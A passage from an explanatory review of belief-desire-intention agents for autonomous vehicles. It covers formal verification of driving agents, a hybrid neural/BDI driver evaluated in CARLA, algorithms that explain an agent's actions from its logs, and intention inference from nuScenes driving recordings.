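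The theorems are about what the car believes, so they would remain true even if the car were about to hit something. Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that `safe` is calculated correctly. Their aim was to show that their added goals and Highway Code habits did not break the safety constraints that Loos and colleagues had verified. They also argue that the right test for a decision-maker is whether it ever deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe, and that one can then ask whether a human operator with the same information would have made the same choice. The result would also save an investigator time. If the agent ordered the car to accelerate into the vehicle ahead, and the code ran as verified, then the agent held a false belief, and the investigator can turn to the sensors, the formula and the abstraction engine.

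Proving that an agent's beliefs match what actually happens requires further assumptions. Dennis and colleagues studied a rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that it actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that it moves where it believes it moves, and that the person stays still. A similar proof for a pedestrian crossing would need assumptions about how people walk, which are much harder to defend.

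The properties are also weaker than they may sound, since a car that never moved would satisfy all of them. "Accelerates only when it believes it is safe" does not imply that the car brakes when it stops believing so. A separate plan handles braking and needs its own theorem. Each theorem can also take a long time to check. Dennis and colleagues call the technology very slow, and checking one property of a satellite coordinating four others took an hour and five minutes, for 3,333 states.

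*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same tools and notes that the checking happens offline, so it does not slow the agent in operation. It also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with what the system is supposed to do. The translation would have to keep the word "believes", because nobody has proved the much stronger claim that the car accelerates only when it is safe.

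### A taxi that chooses what to hit

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used Gwendolen and AJPF for a simulated taxi. The taxi moves north, south, east or west on a square grid, carrying passengers between points and avoiding stationary obstacles. It can detect an obstacle only from a neighbouring square, but then remembers it. If it believes that an obstacle occupies the pick-up or drop-off point, it refuses the ride, and a passenger could understand the refusal from that belief alone.

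The property presented in detail concerns crashes the taxi cannot avoid. Each obstacle has a damage level of low, moderate or high. The agent must choose a direction that leads to low damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction that leads to moderate damage if there is one. In the scenario checked, the taxi has obstacles on three sides, and the simulation treats the remaining side as temporarily blocked. AJPF explored 25,465 environment states and confirmed that the agent always chooses as required.

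"Damage" here means damage to the vehicle, so hitting a pedestrian would probably count as less damaging than hitting a parked van, and the proof would still hold. Verification shows that a program obeys its rule, but people still have to decide whether the rule is acceptable, and here they can at least read it. Fernandes and colleagues describe the work as first results that do not yet deal with real-world interactions, and the taxi's environment has no lanes or moving traffic.

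### A learned driver with a BDI agent in reserve

A BDI agent can also leave most of the driving to a neural network. *ML-MAS* (Al Shukairi and Cardoso, 2023) combines the two in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its agent, written in Jason, another BDI language, has seven plans. Four avoid collisions with obstacles that are crossing nearby, crossing further away, in front of the car, or behind it. The other three prompt the car to move when a light turns green, keep its speed down as it leaves a junction, and free it from traffic jams.

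Twenty times per simulated second, the software decides who drives:

1. If the agent has ordered an action for several frames and they have not run out, the car repeats that action and consults neither the agent nor the network.
2. Otherwise the network proposes a throttle, steering and brake command.
3. The software condenses the sensor data into beliefs. If these trigger no plan, the car obeys the network.
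4. If they do trigger a plan, the agent checks its preconditions. When they hold, the agent's command replaces the network's. When they do not, the network's command stands.

Under the plan for close crossings, for instance, the car brakes hard if it is moving and an obstacle is less than 4.5 m ahead and less than 2 m to the side. It holds the brake for three frames per unit of the speed reading, so a reading of 10 gives 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds. No new belief can end the braking during that time, so the agent is briefly what Rao and Georgeff call blindly committed.

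Al Shukairi and Cardoso tested the combination with two pre-trained networks, LAV and TransFuser. LAV learns from the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles as well as the car's own, and TransFuser learns to imitate driving from fused sensor data. The tests covered the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark, which are set in six simulated towns. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that does both once keeps 35% of its score.

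| Measure, in % (higher is better) | LAV: change with the agent | TransFuser alone | TransFuser with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | +18.1 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Route completion | +18.7 | 85.9 | 98.2 |
| Infraction factor | +8.2 | 51.0 | 48.9 |

They describe TransFuser's rise from 44.8 to 48.4 as 3.6%, so the LAV figures are presumably percentage points too. With LAV, collisions fell from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre. Yet the traffic-jam plan, which tries moves such as reversing when the car has been stuck for three seconds, improved the score most, so a good part of the gain came from getting the car moving again. With TransFuser, the agent made infractions slightly worse, perhaps partly because a car that gets further has more chances to commit them.

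The scores probably overstate how well the agent drives. Al Shukairi and Cardoso wrote the plans after watching learned drivers, mostly LAV, fail on training routes in the same six towns. The agent also gets the colour of the traffic lights directly from the simulator. Simulated time stops until the software finishes computing, so nobody yet knows whether the agent would respond fast enough on a road.

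### What the agent's state explains while the network drives

With LAV, the agent issued 8.1% of the commands and the network 91.9%. For the agent's commands, its beliefs and the plan that fired give the actual reason. But these beliefs contain little detail, because the software reduces more than 50,000 lidar points to 12, the two nearest in each of six directions, and does not classify them. When the car brakes for a cyclist, it can report only an obstacle at a certain distance.

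The rest of the time, the state contains a belief about what the network is commanding but not about why. The agent could report "The learned driver is braking" but not that it is braking for a pedestrian. Often the agent would have no belief about the pedestrian, because the software discards lidar points more than 8 m ahead. The car in the crossing example, travelling at 10 m/s, had to start braking 20 m away to stop gently. Stopping within 8 m would require emergency braking at 6.25 m/s². At that speed, a comfortable stop for a pedestrian therefore has to begin before the agent can detect them.

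An overseer could also misread "no plan active" as "no hazard", when it means only that none of seven conditions holds within a few metres of the car. A plan that fires doesn't show that the agent prevented a crash either, since the network may have been about to brake too. A log of both commands would show whether it was, but only for the first frame, because the network outputs no commands while the agent's action repeats.

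### The case for designing cars this way

Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, recommend the BDI model as a starting point for car makers. They give the example of a car that swerves onto the pavement and kills someone. If its designers cannot trace the decision that led to the swerve, it is hard to say who is responsible, or whether the car embodied the values its makers intended. Umbrello and Yampolskiy use value sensitive design, in which designers ask the people a technology affects what matters to them, then translate the answers into norms and the norms into technical requirements. The BDI model suits two of these values, explainability and verifiability, because it separates high-level decisions from the controllers that carry them out and stores the sequence of sensor inputs and resulting beliefs. Engineers can then see why the car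 chose a manoeuvre and formally verify the choice.

They treat transparency as a means to other values. Publishing all of a car's source code could help people tamper with it, and an open record of driving habits could compromise the passengers' privacy. A transparent system may also be unintelligible to a particular user. The overtaking plan above, for example, is clear to somebody who knows Gwendolen, but as it stands it is useless to a passenger who doesn't.

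Umbrello and Yampolskiy are making a proposal to designers, not reporting on a working car. They want the agent to choose with "decision matrix algorithms", such as AdaBoost, that learn from data how to rank the options. A BDI agent built around a learned ranking could show that the car ranked stopping above swerving, but the reason for that ranking might be as obscure as before. They also concede that the BDI model's rigid structure rules out built-in learning and adaptation, and they leave it to later research to reconcile the model with them.

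### Situations without a plan

That rigidity matters because traffic produces situations that the people who wrote the plans did not foresee. None of the lane-changing agent's seven shared beliefs can represent a cyclist, a closed lane or a car coming the wrong way. Model checking will not expose the omission, because it tries every combination of the beliefs the agent can have but nothing outside them. Al Shukairi and Cardoso filled such gaps in ML-MAS by watching the car fail and writing a plan for that kind of failure. They call this method ad hoc and hope to find more general situations in the research literature.

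Writing more plans helps, but it makes verification harder. Seven yes/no beliefs give 128 combinations to check, and twenty give just over a million. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the growing number of inputs and the slow checker limit what they can verify. They can assume that some combinations never occur, but then the proof holds only on roads where that assumption is true.

An agent with an explicit library of hand-written plans can detect that none of them applies, whereas a driving network produces some command whatever it is shown. "No plan for this situation" would be a valuable message for a safety driver or remote assistant, provided that the car can slow down safely in the meantime. But the agent can detect that it has no suitable plan only if its beliefs reflect what is unusual about the situation. For example, the abstraction engine would report a wrong-way driver 150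 yards away as `car_ahead_in_lane`. This fits the overtaking plan, so the agent would pull out to pass the car as soon as it believed that moving right was safe.

The objection is therefore strong when hand-written plans are a car's only way of deciding what to do in a city. It is weaker on a motorway, where there are fewer kinds of situation, or when the plans only limit what a trained network may do. In that last case, a missing plan leaves the car no worse off than with the network alone, but a badly written one can still do harm, as the reversing manoeuvres in ML-MAS suggest. With LAV, the car left the road slightly more often when the agent could intervene.

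### False beliefs from a neural network

The other main objection is that a BDI program moves the opacity to the perception system. In a car on a real road, a neural network would probably supply the belief `car_ahead_in_lane`. An engineer could read every plan that uses this belief and still not know why the network missed a car.

Several groups have tried to include the perception network in the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and vehicle physics, which ordinary model checking can handle, from the sensor and perception network, which are much harder to analyse. The proof about the first part then relies on an explicit assumption about the second. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the perception component with a model that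 gives a range of probabilities for what happens next and provably errs on the side of caution. They tested it on automatic braking in CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector.

Errors may also cluster in certain conditions. Suppose `safe` is wrongly true in one check out of a thousand, and the car checks once a second. If the errors were spread evenly, the car would form a false belief about every 17 minutes. But *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) examines a perception network for taxiing aircraft that performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. If a car's network behaved similarly, nearly all the false beliefs might come at night, and a safety driver would need to know that far more than the average error rate. The paper proposes verifying the system scenario by scenario.

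Methods like these could eventually turn "accelerates only when it believes it is safe" into a limit on how often the car accelerates when it is not safe. After a particular mistake, an investigator would know which belief was false and which component produced it, which is a real advance on a car with no readable states, but would still not know why the network got it wrong.

Research that builds machine learning into BDI agents has so far done little to close this gap. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 such works and found very few in which learned sensing feeds the agent's beliefs, and no ready-made framework for connecting advanced learned sensing to Jason or similar languages. This is difficult partly because a network's output is uncertain and often overconfident, while a Jason belief is normally either held or not. Agiollo and Omicini suggest logics that carry probabilities or tolerate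 contradictions. Al Shukairi and Cardoso describe an earlier system by Al-Nuaimi and others that instead uses probabilities to choose actions. Its BDI agent drives in a car park, and a model checker estimates during the drive how likely each option is to succeed, to help the agent pick the best one.

The coverage problem has attracted far more work. Of the 62 works on planning in the same survey, 51 have the agent generate new plans, many of them with a large language model. Such an agent can respond to situations that no programmer anticipated. However, most of the plans are free text, which is difficult to verify, and a language model may invent steps that fail or break the law. Only a few of the systems produce plans in a formal notation. If a language model wrote a new Gwendolen plan while the car was in the workshop, AJPF could check it like any other plan, and an engineer could read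 it and reject it. A check that takes an hour would be too slow if the model wrote the plan while the car waited at a junction.

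## Answering "why" from a BDI agent's record

When a BDI car changes lane, its reasons are stored in the program as named beliefs, goals and plans. If a passenger asks "Why did you do that?", software still has to pick out the few that matter and put them into a sentence. It does this using a tree of the agent's goals and plans, which shows the options the agent had, and an event log of what the agent did.

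### The goal-plan tree and the log

A goal-plan tree begins with the agent's main goal and branches into the subgoals and actions that can achieve it. At some goals the agent has to complete every branch, often in a fixed order, while at others it chooses one. A branch may have a condition, which the agent must believe before it can take that branch. This invented tree covers a motorway journey in Britain:

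- Reach the destination (choose one)
  - Drive by motorway, if the motorway is open (in order)
    - Join the motorway
    - Make progress (choose one)
      - Overtake, if there is a slower car ahead and moving right is safe (in order)
        - Change to the right-hand lane
        - Drive past the slower car
      - Stay in lane
    - Leave at the exit
  - Drive by the coast road, if the coast road is open

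For one lane change, the log might contain these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Belief added: slower car ahead |
| 4.2 s | Belief added: moving right is safe |
| 4.3 s | Plan selected: overtake |
| 4.4 s | Action: change to the right-hand lane |
| 7.9 s | Belief removed: moving right is safe |

If the passenger asks at 10 seconds why the car changed lanes, the software has to recover what the car believed at 4.3 seconds. The car's current beliefs would not give a good reason for the lane change, because it no longer believes that moving right is safe.

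*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that answers "why" questions about agents written in Gwendolen. Starting from an action, it searches back through the log for the latest point at which the agent selected a plan containing that action. A Gwendolen agent can switch between several intentions, so each is numbered to keep the search within the one that led to the action. The prototype then finds the beliefs that satisfied the plan's guard and the event that triggered the plan. It stops there by default, but the user can click on a belief in the answer to ask why the agent held it, and trace the explanation back to something the agent perceived or started with. A dictionary written for each application translates code such as `safe_right` into ordinary words. The developers of a drone for inspecting oil rigs and wind farms thought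 the explanations would be useful to their expert users, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tested them formally.

### Four answers for one lane change

The record can supply at least four kinds of answer to "Why did you change lane?"

| Kind of answer | Where the software finds it | For this lane change | What the listener can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal above the action | One level up the tree | "To overtake." | Understand what the manoeuvre is |
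| Enabling belief | The condition on the chosen branch | "There was a slower car ahead and it was safe to move right." | Compare it with the road |
| Next step | A later action that depends on this one | "So that I can drive past the slower car." | Predict the next movement |
| Valuing | A stored preference between branches | "Overtaking is quicker than staying in lane." | Object, or change a setting |

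The enabling belief is the most useful answer for a safety driver because it can expose a mistake. If there were a motorcycle in the right-hand lane, the other three answers would be the same.

*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) points out that when an event triggers a plan directly, the resulting intention has no explicit goal, even though the designer had one in mind. In ML-MAS, beliefs about obstacles trigger the emergency-braking plans in this way. Software explaining why the car braked could report the obstacle, but it would have to get the purpose, "to avoid a collision", from somewhere other than the agent's goals. The paper proposes an extended kind of plan that ties such reactions to a goal.

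Valuings, the agent's preferences among its options, are missing from the record more often. By default, Gwendolen and Jason run the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If a car overtakes because the overtaking plan comes first, "overtaking is quicker" is only a guess about why the programmer chose that order. For the answer to be faithful, the agent has to store its preferences and use them when it chooses a plan.

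### How many reasons to give

Winikoff and colleagues combine all four kinds of answer. For a given action, their algorithm collects:

1. the goals above it, except those where the agent merely chose one branch, because the chosen branch is more informative;
2. the beliefs that made the action and the branches leading to it possible, and those that ruled out other branches;
3. the preference that decided between branches when more than one was available;
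4. any later step that the action makes possible, and any alternative that the agent had already tried without success.

If the coast road is closed, the full answer to why the car changed lane is roughly: "I wanted to drive by motorway and to overtake. The motorway was open and the coast road was not. There was a slower car ahead, I could move right safely, and I preferred overtaking to staying in lane. I had to change lane to drive past." All of this is true, but few passengers who ask about the lane change would want to hear about the coast road.

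Asking what the listener expected instead can shorten an explanation. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extends the algorithm to questions of the form "Why did you do this instead of that?" The extended algorithm removes the goals and conditions that both actions share, along with the preconditions of earlier steps. If the passenger asks why the car changed lane instead of staying in lane, the answer omits everything about the route and keeps the goal of overtaking, its two conditions and the preference. In Winikoff's tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew any further once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

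However, people seem to want more than the shortest possible answer. *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared three kinds of explanation, each giving one reason: the goal above the action, the belief that enabled it, or the next step. Thirty people, ten for each kind, rated explanations of 11 actions in making pancakes. Goals did slightly better on average, but the best kind depended on the action, and every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. For an action that begins a new phase, Broekens and colleagues suggest giving the goal and the condition that enabled it. A lane change begins the overtaking phase, so their advice would produce something like "Overtaking, because the car ahead is slower".

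In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) similarly conclude that single-reason explanations are too short, based on a study in which 74 people imagined a phone assistant unexpectedly buying a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Participants ranked five explanations made from different combinations of beliefs, desires, valuings and links to later steps. The combination of beliefs and valuings ranked first, ahead of shorter versions with only one of the two. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, a belief by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7. Including a link cut the odds to about a third, but only the longest explanation had one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

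In an earlier survey of 109 people about an agent fetching coffee, respondents also favoured explanations that cited valuings, or what the agent prefers. The records of driving agents written in Gwendolen and Jason would normally lack this kind of reason. To please passengers, a designer could add a plausible preference to the explanation, but this would make it less faithful to the agent's actual reasoning.

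There is also evidence that a long explanation can be worse than none. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people given the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given no explanation. Winikoff could treat this lost confidence as a drawback because both systems were meant to be trustworthy, but it might be the right reaction to a car that has misread the road.

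### From program events to passengers' questions

Winikoff and colleagues' original mechanism attaches no times to its reasons, which is a problem when an agent repeats an action. A car may overtake five times on one journey, each time because of different beliefs. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore time-stamps every reason and derives the reasons from the plans the agent ran. The agent sends its actions, goals, beliefs and plans to a separate explainer as it works. A person or another agent can then send an "AskWhy" message that names an action, a time and, optionally, an alternative. The "TellWhy" reply contains the set of reasons.

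Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues demonstrate their explainer on a cleaning robot, whose log they converted by hand. The robot picks up some garbage at step 2, and an excerpt from the explainer's output lists eight reasons: five nested goals, with names like `ensure_pick_rec`, and three conditions, including the presence of garbage at that spot. This is informative for a programmer but needs translating for anyone else. When the log lacks some information, the explainer leaves out the corresponding reason. It does not yet fully handle plans triggered by a change of belief, which is a serious gap for driving because so many manoeuvres are reactions to something the car has just detected.

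*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) addresses the translation problem by proposing an account of the same events at three levels. For a lane change, a developer might read at the implementation level that the agent had selected a certain Jason plan and finished the action `change_right`. At the design level, a designer would read that the agent had formed an intention to overtake because it had adopted a new goal. At the domain level, a passenger would read that the car was overtaking a slower one. Rules map events from each level to the one above, and users choose the level at which to read the account and ask questions. The prototype covers only the first two levels, so it does not yet produce the account meant for passengers.

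Mauri and Minor (2025), in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users*, start from the passenger's question instead. Their example is a simulated fleet of self-driving electric trikes that people book on demand. In a preliminary survey, potential users wanted to ask things like "Why is my trike late?" No single goal or plan in the agent corresponds to lateness, so the designers list possible answers in advance and write a test for each. To check whether an earlier customer caused the delay, the software:

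1. finds the log entry in which the trike committed to the passenger's trip;
2. searches back from there for the previous customer's trip;
3. looks up the latest estimate of when that trip would end;
4. confirms the answer if that time is later than the passenger's start time.

A language model then puts the confirmed answer into everyday words, such as "I will be late because another customer trip was planned before yours." The answer has already been tested, so the language model does not have to work out the cause. It could still add a false detail, which a designer would need to check for.

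The test can only choose from a list of candidate causes, and the simulation does not yet include causes such as traffic jams. On a real street, a jam might delay the previous trip, and the test would then wrongly identify the previous customer as the cause. Mauri and Minor had not finished the software or tested it with users, though they planned to study what people would actually ask.

### When a robot should explain itself

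The explanations described so far are given only when someone asks. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) studies when a robot should offer one unprompted. In one of its scenarios, a person tells a kitchen robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The cups are on a table nearer to the robot, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door while holding them.

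Thirty-three students, doctoral researchers and academic staff took part online. They saw a picture of the kitchen and read up to six short descriptions of unexpected behaviour. For each, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated six possible explanations. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation would have a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised.

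| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people want a concise explanation of the intention behind a confusing action and the circumstances that led to it. The low score for goals does not necessarily contradict Broekens and colleagues, because the two studies used different goals. Broekens and colleagues gave the goal directly above the action, whereas a high-level goal in the kitchen would often be something the user had just asked for. Similarly, "to overtake" might be a helpful explanation of a lane change, but "to reach your destination" would not.

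From these results, Wang and colleagues developed two algorithms and implemented them in Jason. The first decides when to explain:

1. For each action, keep a set of the actions that the user expects to follow it. The sets can start empty or contain familiar pairs, such as opening a door and going through it.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, compare each step with the one before.
3. If a step is not in the expected set, mark it for explanation.
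4. Add it to the set, so that the robot does not explain the same pair again.

The second decides what to include:

1. Collect the conditions attached to the intentions above the current one.
2. Go through the remaining steps of the plan until one of them changes any of those conditions.
3. Report the conditions, together with the steps up to and including that one.

For the dishwasher, this gives the belief that the door is closed and the steps of going to the dishwasher and opening it. A designer would have to adapt both algorithms for the lane change. The first compares steps within a single plan, so it would not flag a lane change that was the first step of a new plan. The written description of the second includes the current intention's own conditions, but its formula includes only those of the intention's parents. As published, the formula would leave out the slower car and the safe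 gap, because both are conditions of the overtaking plan itself.

### From the kitchen to a moving car

The advice to give an intention and the circumstances behind it probably applies to passengers too. The rule about surprise is less likely to work for a safety driver. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian keeps driving, as it does most of the time, so the algorithm finds no unexpected action to explain. The safety driver needs to know what the car believes about the crossing even when its behaviour looks normal.

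Whether a passenger is surprised also depends on more than the car's previous action. A passenger who has seen 50 lane changes to the right may still be surprised by the next one if the car's exit is 300 metres ahead on the left. The algorithm would give no explanation because it had already explained that pair of actions. Its expected sets would need to take the route and the traffic into account.

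Timing also differs. Wang and colleagues' robot explains a surprising action before carrying it out, and a short delay is acceptable. A car that has to brake hard must brake before it explains. Participants in the kitchen study also had time to read and compare six sentences about a still picture, and were in no danger. The surveys on pancakes, coffee and bus tickets also involved no danger or time pressure, and mostly measured what people liked. Someone may prefer to read that overtaking is quicker, but get more help from "motorcycle on the right" when deciding whether to take over. Finding out which explanation leads to better decisions requires experiments with people in cars or driving simulators.

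### The cost of keeping a record

Every answer depends on the log, but Koeman and colleagues warn that logs tend to be long and that producing them can slow the agent considerably. They reuse a method that stores changes in the agent's beliefs and goals instead of its full state at every step, and reconstructs the state when needed.

Storing only changes in belief can make the record much smaller. The lane-changing agent in the previous section has seven shared beliefs. If it decided 20 times a second, as ML-MAS does, storing all seven each time would produce 504,000 values an hour. If each belief changed twice a minute, storing only the changes would produce 840. Flicker would reduce the saving, since a single belief that switched at every reading could add up to 72,000 entries an hour.

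Mauri and Minor log every change to a belief, but only those decisions that a programmer has marked, such as a trike committing to a customer. This suits a fixed list of questions, but an investigator may ask about a decision that nobody marked. A record of beliefs is also not enough to explain why a belief was false. To find out why the agent wrongly believed `safe_right`, an engineer needs the sensor data from that moment, which takes up far more space than the agent's log.

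### Why the car did not do what someone expected

Passengers and investigators will often ask why something did not happen, such as why the car followed a lorry for ten minutes without overtaking. These questions are harder to answer because the log has no entry for a manoeuvre the car did not make. Koeman and colleagues left such questions for later work.

*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) answers "why" questions by comparing plans. The user names the agent's action and the action they expected. The software finds the plan behind the actual action, then picks, from the plans that contain the expected action, the one whose preconditions are most similar to the first plan's. It lists the preconditions that only this second plan has and searches back through the log for the last event that made each one false.

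One of the three test cases is a simulated car that usually turns right at a junction on the way home but turns left after a traffic report. When asked why the car did not turn right, the software finds that the right-turn plan needed the belief `route_choice(I,right)`, which the car had dropped before it chose a plan. A passenger would learn little from that answer, because the useful reason is the heavy traffic that made the car reconsider its route. The software can trace the answer back to the traffic only if the log links the traffic report to the dropped belief.

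For the car behind the lorry, the same method could show that overtaking required `safe_right` and find when the car stopped believing it. If the car had never believed it during the journey, the method would have to report that instead. The method also works less well when both plans were possible, because the reason then lies in how the agent chose between them, which the log must record separately. In the worst case, the search time grows with the length of the log, although a question about the last few seconds would rarely need a long search.

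Questions about the future need a different method. A remote assistant might ask why a waiting car will not pull out. For such questions, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests a "dry run", in which the explainer makes the agent consider the requested action and identifies what prevents it from selecting the plan. This would probably require changes to the agent. In a car, the designer would also have to ensure that the dry run could not send commands to the wheels.

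## Inferring a car's intentions from its recorded driving

The explanations in the previous section all depend on a log of the program's beliefs, goals and plans. A car driven by a neural network keeps no such log, and a manufacturer that has one may refuse to share it. An outsider can still record where the car was, what was around it and what it did next, and try to infer its goals from many such recordings.

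In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) infer a car's intentions from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Their method explains actions by their purpose (teleological explanation) and needs no access to the car's software.

### Turning recordings into a graph

For the *nuScenes* dataset, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two Renault Zoes fitted with cameras, radar and lidar around Boston and Singapore. They picked 1,000 interesting scenes of 20 seconds each, such as busy junctions, roadworks and people crossing where they shouldn't. Montese and colleagues used the 830 scenes that had suitable labels and measurements, about 4.6 hours of driving with a snapshot every half second.

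They describe the car's situation in each snapshot with eleven predicates:

| Predicate | Possible values | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Stopped, slow, medium, high | The car's speed |
| Steering | Forward, left, right | The steering angle |
| LanePosition | Aligned with the lane, opposite to it, on a dividing line, none | The car's position and the map |
| BlockProgress | Start, middle or end of the lane, intersection, none | The car's position and the map |
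| NextIntersection | Left, right, straight, none | The car's later movement |
| StopAreaNearby | Stop sign, yield sign, place to give way before turning, none | The map |
| CrosswalkNearby | Yes, no | The map |
| TrafficLightNearby | Yes, no (whatever its colour) | The map |
| PedestrianNearby | Yes, no | Human labels |
| TwoWheelNearby (with a rider) | Yes, no | Human labels |
| ObjectsNearby (such as moving cars or traffic cones) | Yes, no | Human labels |

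nuScenes does not label the car's actions, so Montese and colleagues worked them out from its speed, acceleration and steering. The car can idle, go straight, accelerate, brake or turn, or combine some of these, as when it accelerates while turning right.

They then built a policy graph. Each node is a state, meaning one combination of predicate values, and each arrow is an action that took the car from one state to another. The probability of an arrow has two factors:

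P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is how often the car chose action a in state s, and the second is how often that action led to state s′. If the car braked on 8 of its 10 visits to a state, and 6 of those 8 led to a standstill, the arrow from that state to the standstill has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The eleven predicates allow 122,880 combinations, most of which never occur. The thesis behind the paper, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024), reports 2,153 states for a graph with the same predicates. Each state has about 15 snapshots on average, and many of the probabilities must therefore come from very few observations.

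### Desires and the intention value

The graph so far contains no information about the car's purposes. An analyst adds these by listing desires the car might have. Each desire d consists of a set of states, S_d, and a set of suitable actions, A_d. For the desire to let pedestrians cross at a crossing, S_d contains every state in which the car is moving with a crossing and a pedestrian in front of it, and A_d contains braking and stopping. The car fulfils the desire when it takes an action in A_d while in a state in S_d.

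Montese and colleagues also include unsafe desires, such as ignoring pedestrians or a stop sign, so that the method can flag dangerous driving. They do not assume that anyone designed the car to have these desires.

The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that the car, starting from state s, will reach S_d and take a suitable action there. For each path through the graph that ends in S_d, the software multiplies the probability of the path by the probability of a suitable action at the end, then adds up the results:

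I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(action in A_d | last state of the path)

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing, and the graph gives a probability of 0.6 that it will reach a state where the crossing and a pedestrian are in front of it. If it brakes or stops in that state 90% of the time, the intention value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A second path with a probability of 0.1, after which the car brakes half the time, would add 0.05. The software excludes paths on which the car has already fulfilled the desire, because counting them again could push the total above 1.

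Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when this value reaches a threshold they set at 0.5. The value here is 0.54, so the car "intends" to let the pedestrian cross. A higher threshold would make the attributed intentions more reliable but leave more of the driving unexplained.

They call this number the commitment threshold, but the car has not committed to anything in Bratman's sense. The intention value is an observer's forecast of what the car will do, based on what it did in similar situations. The value also depends on events outside the car. A car that always stops for pedestrians gets a low value on an empty road because it is unlikely to meet one.

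### The results on nuScenes

| Desire | Share of driving in which the method attributes the intention | Probability of fulfilment once attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire on the list | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that much of the car's behaviour is interpretable and that the explanations are reliable. But the top row is less impressive than it looks because staying in lane is by far the most common intention. Telling a passenger that the car intends to stay in its lane is accurate but seldom useful. The rarer intentions matter more, but the evidence on them is limited. The 1.0% for letting pedestrians cross amounts to less than three minutes of driving.

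Montese's thesis defines the last column as the average intention value over all the states that reach the threshold. It does not count how often the car went on to do what the method predicted. With a threshold of 0.5, the average cannot fall below 50%, and the same recordings are used to make the forecast and to score it. If the car was in a state only once, whatever it did next gets a probability of 100%. A fairer test would build the graph from some of the scenes and count fulfilled intentions in the rest. The thesis sets aside 58 scenes for testing, but uses them to measure how well the graph predicts individual actions and states.

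The shares for safe and unsafe desires add up to 81.6%, but the share for any desire is only 75.7%, so the two groups must overlap in about 5.9% of the driving. Nearly every time the method attributes an unsafe intention, it also attributes a safe one, because one action can fulfil several desires. For example, a car that drives straight on towards a pedestrian is both ignoring the pedestrian and keeping to its lane.

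The desire to ignore a stop sign covers any action other than braking or stopping while the car is moving near the sign. The thesis counts a sign as near if it is within a 12 m long rectangle in front of the car. A car that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes to a stop at the line therefore fulfills the desire to ignore the sign and then the desire to stop for it. The 3.2% may include real violations, but someone would have to watch the scenes to find them.

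Montese and colleagues also compared day and night driving. At night, the method never attributed to the car an intention to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. They suggest that the car may detect signs poorly in the dark, that the labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. Poor detection is an unlikely cause because their definitions of the two desires cover the same states and opposite actions, so a car that missed a sign and drove on would count as ignoring it. Since neither intention appeared, the car was probably never moving near a mapped stop sign at night.

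### Scene 1084

The most instructive recording, scene 1084, shows the car joining a main road and starting to move left into another lane. When it has almost finished, a second vehicle cuts in from the far left without signalling. The car brakes almost to a stop, and the other vehicle slows down too. The car then completes its lane change and drives straight on.

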